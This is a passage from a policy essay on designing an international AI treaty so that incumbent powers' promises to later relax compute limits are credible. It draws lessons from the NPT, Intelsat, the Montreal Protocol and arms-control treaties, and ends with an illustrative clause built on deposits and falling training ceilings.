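| Widen access to GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Work with the government on a release process | On wider offer by mid-July | About 3 weeks | Kept |

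The companies mostly kept their promises of access, which brought them customers, and the delays were short. The two withdrawn promises differ in ways that would matter for a treaty. Anthropic would have lost ground to its rivals by pausing, and the offer of more chips came from an administration that left office a week later. Neither withdrawal led to a penalty heavy enough to reverse it.

Foreign governments may find the next case harder to judge. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government previews of new models, but the threshold that determines which models qualify is classified, according to RUSI's commentary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework for these previews either. A country waiting for access to an American model may therefore be unable to tell whether Washington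 is following its own rules or has changed them.

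## Treaty terms that could make later relaxation credible

A treaty can change what happens if a government breaks its promise, though it cannot make the government want to keep it. An incumbent weighs what it would lose by keeping the promise against the penalty it expects for breaking it, so drafters can reduce that loss, raise the penalty or make the penalty more certain. Article VI of the NPT does none of these, but other agreements do, some of them successfully.

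### A term that runs out

If an agreement lapses unless latecomers vote to renew it, they can punish a broken promise by withholding their votes instead of organising a walkout. The penalty is no heavier than under a permanent treaty, but it is easier to impose and so more likely.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, gives a different reason for fixed terms. In her model, governments sign an agreement before they know how it will divide the gains between them, and a limited term lets them renegotiate once they have learned this from experience. She finds that the parties to the NPT faced this kind of uncertainty in 1968 and chose the solution her model predicts, a first term of 25 years. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 had proposed unlimited duration.

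A fixed term meant to give parties time to learn does not necessarily give anyone lasting leverage. By 1995 most parties had learned that the NPT made them safer, so they made it permanent and gave up their best means of pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. An AI treaty meant to preserve this leverage would have to rule out indefinite extension and count latecomers' votes separately. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a similar rule for decisions about money. If consensus fails, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

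Koremenos also notes that renegotiation is less useful when there is a lot of "noise", her term for changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. This problem could be severe for AI. If Kenya's AI companies stagnated during a five-year limit on training, the limit might be the cause, but so might expensive electricity or the departure of engineers. Kenya's government would struggle to tell whether renewal was a good deal.

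Latecomers might also fear the treaty's expiry more than incumbents do. If one ceiling applied to everyone, its expiry would free the United States and China to race each other, while most latecomers would still lack the chips to take part. Latecomers would therefore probably vote to renew the treaty even if the incumbents had broken every promise.

### A first deal with a date for the second

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 on terms that its members had already agreed to replace. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The study defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant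 cognitive tasks.

The United States had a long technological lead in 1964 and obtained generous terms. It held 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. Its partners (European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia) had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

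In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The interim agreement required it to convene talks, and required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the options first. The committee reported in December 1968, the talks opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however heavily the country used the system, and transferred management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat.

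A dominant state thus gave up control as it had promised more than eight years earlier. According to Forethought, the promise was a small sacrifice for the United States because everyone expected its lead to shrink anyway and it cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their soil and to vote to reserve radio frequencies for satellites in an international body where each country had one vote.

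An AI incumbent might expect its lead to grow instead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues more generally that a state expecting to become more powerful loses an opportunity when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. Such a state would prefer vague promises and an easy exit.

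Intelsat is also a better precedent for allies than for poorer latecomers. Within a month of passing its satellite law in 1962, the United States had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand equal votes. The old voting shares stayed in force until the new agreements replaced them, so delay benefited the United States, which had tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

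An AI agreement could reverse that incentive by reducing the incumbents' share of the votes for each year that renegotiation ran late. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is a later proposal that draws heavily on Intelsat and includes draft treaty text. It avoids locking in major decisions where possible. That is sensible for choices nobody can yet make well, but latecomers should still insist that the treaty set the date of the next negotiation and the consequences of missing it.

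### Dates and matching steps

A deadline makes it clear when a party has broken its promise, but this makes a penalty more likely only if somebody is prepared to impose one. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments had to submit new national plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did better than Article VI, which sets no deadline for disarmament. It gave countries with chemical weapons ten years from 1997 to destroy them under inspection, with a possible extension of up to five years. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. But they did finish, and until then everyone could see how late they were.

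The Montreal Protocol has more detailed schedules. Its *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat), which covers developing countries, required them to freeze their use of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, at the 2009–2010 average from 2013. They then had to cut it to 90% of that level in 2015, 65% in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. The limit falls to zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance, mainly for servicing old equipment.

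An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 set similar steps for HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. For most developing countries the first target is only a freeze, so the cuts that start in 2029 will be a harder test.

Dated steps work only if the figures used to check them are reliable. In November 2026 the parties discussed a gap between reported emissions of one of these gases, HFC-23, and the levels scientists observe in the atmosphere. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed only to encourage countries to share data voluntarily and to ask for more analysis. An AI treaty should therefore attach its dates to things inspectors can count, such as chips installed in a shared data centre. It can also set a date by which experts must report on whether advanced AI is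 safe, even though nobody can schedule when it will become safe.

Incumbents and latecomers can also carry out their promises in parallel. START I reduced American and Soviet long-range forces together, in three phases over seven years. Each country could see what the other had done in one phase before starting the next.

Suppose an incumbent would lose 10 by sharing everything it had promised and gain 15 from latecomers' co-operation (the numbers are invented). If latecomers co-operate fully at the start, the incumbent already has its 15 and can avoid losing 10 by defaulting. If both sides divide the exchange into five equal steps, the incumbent loses 2 with each delivery and gains 3 from the next piece of co-operation. It has reason to continue, because a default would end the exchange.

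This works until the last step, when one side has nothing left to withhold. The side that delivers last may then default, with the incumbent keeping what it owes or the latecomers taking the benefits and leaving. Making the final step small limits what either side could gain by defaulting.

Some concessions are also hard to divide into stages. A latecomer can agree to stay below a training ceiling one year at a time, but if its best engineers emigrate in the first year, refusing to renew the agreement will not bring them back.

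### Money before obedience

The Montreal Protocol goes furthest in making poorer countries' duties depend on what richer countries deliver. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main controlled chemicals could delay their first cuts by ten years, so the heaviest users had to act first. The NPT instead required states without nuclear weapons to forgo them before the nuclear powers disarmed.

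Article 5 adds that developing countries' ability to carry out their duties "will depend upon the effective implementation" of promises of money and technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because this help was inadequate, it can notify the protocol's secretariat. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until then, nobody may use the non-compliance procedure against the country.

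This gives the recipient country a recognised defence if donors default, though its duties remain and the other parties still decide the outcome. Under the NPT, by contrast, Brazil can cite slow disarmament to refuse voluntary inspections, but not to escape those it has already accepted.

The money comes through the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed it as an interim scheme for 1991 to 1993. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, a law journal article, explains that such help was a response to developing countries' reluctance to ratify. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create the fund. IGSD, an environmental institute in Washington, says in its *Replenishment Report* (2023) that developing countries hold seven of the fourteen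 seats on the committee that runs the fund.

Donors have kept paying into the Multilateral Fund for more than three decades. The Fund's figures show a budget of $160 million for the first three years, between $450 million and $573 million for each of the next ten three-year periods, and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that pledges up to 2025 totaled $5.14 billion, that the Fund had disbursed $3.90 billion of this, and that it had assisted 144 countries.

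The scheme helped keep the bargain partly because it was cheap. All the pledges of those 35 years add up to less than one month of Anthropic's current revenue. Industry also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI has no comparable substitute. AI incumbents could easily pay on the same scale, but that might not compensate latecomers for giving up frontier AI.

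Regular payments limit what recipients lose if donors stop, because recipients will have complied only up to that point. But the fund depends on new pledges every three years. Before the November 2026 negotiations, the protocol's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, 41% to 57% of the estimate and 28% less than the previous budget. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is carried over.

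The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate and says it uses unspent funds, so the shortfall may matter less than it appears. Other donors' promises have proved even weaker. Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public pledges to help developing countries tackle climate change had dropped by more than 70% in 2026.

AI incumbents could go further and deposit the full amount with a custodian when the treaty took effect, with instructions to release it on fixed dates. Latecomers would then not have to persuade a future American Congress to pay. The custodian would need to hold the money where no incumbent could freeze it, which rules out most large banks that depend on access to dollars.

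### Who decides that a condition is met

Each nuclear-weapon state judges for itself whether the world is safe enough for it to disarm. If an outside body judged whether it was safe to relax AI restrictions, an incumbent would find it harder to present a broken promise as caution, so it would be more likely to face a penalty.

Finke considers giving this task to a council of experts in AI safety. The council might estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits, since the limits are worth keeping only while they make a substantial difference. Governments want to know exactly this, but they might not accept the council's answer. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about AI escaping human control, and either might be more or less cautious than the experts.

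Narrower questions would leave governments more discretion. The council could judge whether developers can prove mathematically that a useful class of AI systems meets safety requirements, or whether researchers can list and explain all the concepts inside a model that determine its output. Finke does not think either achievement alone would show that unrestricted development is safe.

The ozone panel is a useful precedent because it assesses needs independently. Its weakness is that the parties set the budget, and in 2026 they chose a figure far below the panel's estimate. An AI council would have more influence if its findings took effect unless governments voted them down. For instance, a ceiling might rise 90 days after the council certified that the condition was met, unless a majority of incumbents and a majority of latecomers both objected.

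Such a rule would make the choice of experts highly political, especially since many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Latecomers could ask for half the seats, the share developing countries hold on the Multilateral Fund's committee. An evenly divided council might then deadlock, which would leave the limits in place.

### Finke's five-year agreement

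Finke surveyed eight cases: the NPT, the START treaty and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the TPNW, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone agreements, which he counts as one. None has criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a state can leave before then.

A treaty with no end date can still end. Scher and colleagues mention the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which its members replaced in 1994 with rules under the new World Trade Organization, and the INF Treaty, which collapsed after the United States withdrew. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, went further. With two years' notice, any member could end the treaty for all of them at the end of 1936 or later. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits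 ended on the first possible date.

Finke grades seven ways of ending or loosening AI limits against four standards. Accuracy is whether a condition reflects the real danger, and verifiability is whether everyone can tell when it is met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves governments to decide, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
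|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written in | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

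Finke would give most weight to accuracy, then to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. By that ranking, the best condition is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. But nobody has worked out how to measure it adequately, so he recommends a short agreement that gives governments time to do so.

Under his plan, limits on training would apply for five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits and later judge whether those conditions had been met. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

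A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have time to respond. Of the 86 international agreements in a set he cites, only about 28% had a shorter notice period. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

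#### Conditions left for later

Finke's plan resembles Article VI in a way that should worry latecomers, who would accept limits immediately while the terms for loosening them depended on a later negotiation. He draws the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before agreeing on cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed only two years later, so leaving the hard part for later can work. But in 1985 governments postponed the restrictions, so nobody gave up anything while the talks continued, whereas Finke would impose the restrictions first and postpone the conditions for lifting them.

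Finke's plan avoids the worst feature of the NPT's Article VI. When nuclear disarmament talks stall, non-nuclear-weapon states remain bound and the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. Under Finke's plan, the limits would end for everyone if the talks failed, so no government could keep latecomers bound for decades by refusing to agree on conditions.

It may replace that problem with another. A government that wanted unrestricted AI could get it by refusing every proposed condition for five years. Governments that feared unrestricted AI might therefore accept an extension without any conditions. If they did this repeatedly, which Finke does not propose, latecomers would again be waiting under temporary limits that never ended. Many latecomers might also have no part in drafting the conditions, because Finke assumes the NATO countries and China would join first and then press others to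 join.

The treaty could reduce these risks by including from the start a modest set of conditions for relaxing its limits, which would apply unless the members agreed on better ones. Finke suggests two ways to begin developing such conditions now. Researchers could survey American and Chinese experts on which safety methods they consider most promising, and AI companies could develop their existing pre-release tests into conditions that would justify relaxing a treaty. The fallback conditions would probably be crude, but they would give governments a definite text to improve, which Article VI did not.

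### Why a default should not lift the limits

The limits exist because frontier AI may be dangerous, and it does not become safer when an incumbent misses a payment or a deadline. If a treaty term automatically freed latecomers by raising the training ceiling as a punishment, everyone would bear the risk, including the latecomers whom the incumbent had let down.

The objection is right about ceilings that protect everyone. If the NPT had released all its members whenever the superpowers missed a target for cutting warheads, a quarrel about American missiles could have started an arms race in South America. Drafters of an AI treaty should guard against the same risk, and they can do so by tightening the limits on the incumbent when it defaults, rather than releasing everyone. The incumbent might lose part of its permitted training, some of its votes or its right to exemptions, while the ceiling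 for everyone else stayed the same.

This would also make safety a less convenient excuse for keeping limits unequal. Suppose incumbents may train larger models than latecomers but have promised to end the difference by a certain date. If they then argue that training at the higher level is too dangerous for others, they should have to stop it themselves. A government that sincerely believed in the danger could accept that, but one using the argument to protect its lead would have to give up the lead.

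Lower ceilings would not take away the models an incumbent had already trained, so the penalty would be weakest against a country that was far ahead. Rivals would also have reason to allege defaults to slow each other down, so the promise should be one that inspectors can check easily.

### A sample clause

Suppose a treaty allows incumbents to train models with up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations and everyone else to use up to 10<sup>23</sup>. An invented clause for ending this difference might provide that:

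- by 1 January 2030 each incumbent opens a supervised training centre with the power of 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, where latecomers may train models up to the incumbents' ceiling;
- when the treaty takes effect, each incumbent deposits $1.2 billion with a custodian, who returns whatever is left once inspectors certify that the centre is open;
- for each month of delay, the custodian pays latecomers $50 million from the deposit of the incumbent responsible;
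- for each full quarter of delay, that incumbent's own ceiling halves until it reaches 10<sup>23</sup>, and certification restores it;
- a delay never raises the latecomers' ceiling outside the centres.

The table follows one incumbent through three outcomes.

| | Kept: opens on 1 January 2030 | Late: opens on 1 November 2030 | Broken: never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latecomers' ceiling in this centre | 10<sup>25</sup> from January 2030 | 10<sup>25</sup> from November 2030 | No access |
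| Paid to latecomers | Nothing | $500 million | $1.2 billion by January 2032 |
| Incumbent's lowest ceiling | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> from October 2031 |

At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the chips would cost about $1 billion. The deposit is larger, and because the custodian already holds it, the chance of losing it after a default is close to 100%. But the incumbent would also have to pay for buildings and electricity, and it might dislike helping future competitors far more than losing $1.2 billion. The falling ceiling is meant for an incumbent that would rather lose the deposit than deliver the chips.

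The ceiling has to fall quickly. Halving it every quarter would divide it by 16 in a year. Better algorithms would offset only a factor of three in that time, on the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so the most capable model the incumbent could lawfully train would become weaker. If the ceiling halved only once a year, better algorithms would more than offset the cut, and the incumbent could keep improving its models while in default.

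Each incumbent has its own deadline and penalty, so that rivalry between incumbents helps latecomers. If China opened its centre and the United States did not, the American ceiling would fall while the Chinese one stayed at 10<sup>25</sup>. Latecomers could hardly enforce that penalty against the United States by themselves, but China would have a strong reason to insist on it.

For the same reason, the United States might leave the treaty. With four months' notice, it could leave after its ceiling had halved only once. With the twelve months' notice that the TPNW requires, its ceiling would fall to 6.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> before it could leave. The treaty could keep the shorter period for the emergency that Finke describes, in which an outsider is catching up. It could also require any incumbent that leaves while in default to forfeit the rest of its deposit.

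The clause is weakest if the United States and China default together. Neither would then have a reason to police the other, and inspectors could only report what both were doing. The latecomers would receive $2.4 billion, but they could not use it to build their own training centres if the incumbents persuaded chipmakers not to sell to them. The chipmaking countries would therefore have to promise in the treaty that, after a default, they would supply chips to a centre run by the latecomers under the same inspection. Taiwan would have to keep that promise against the wishes of the United States, which protects it.
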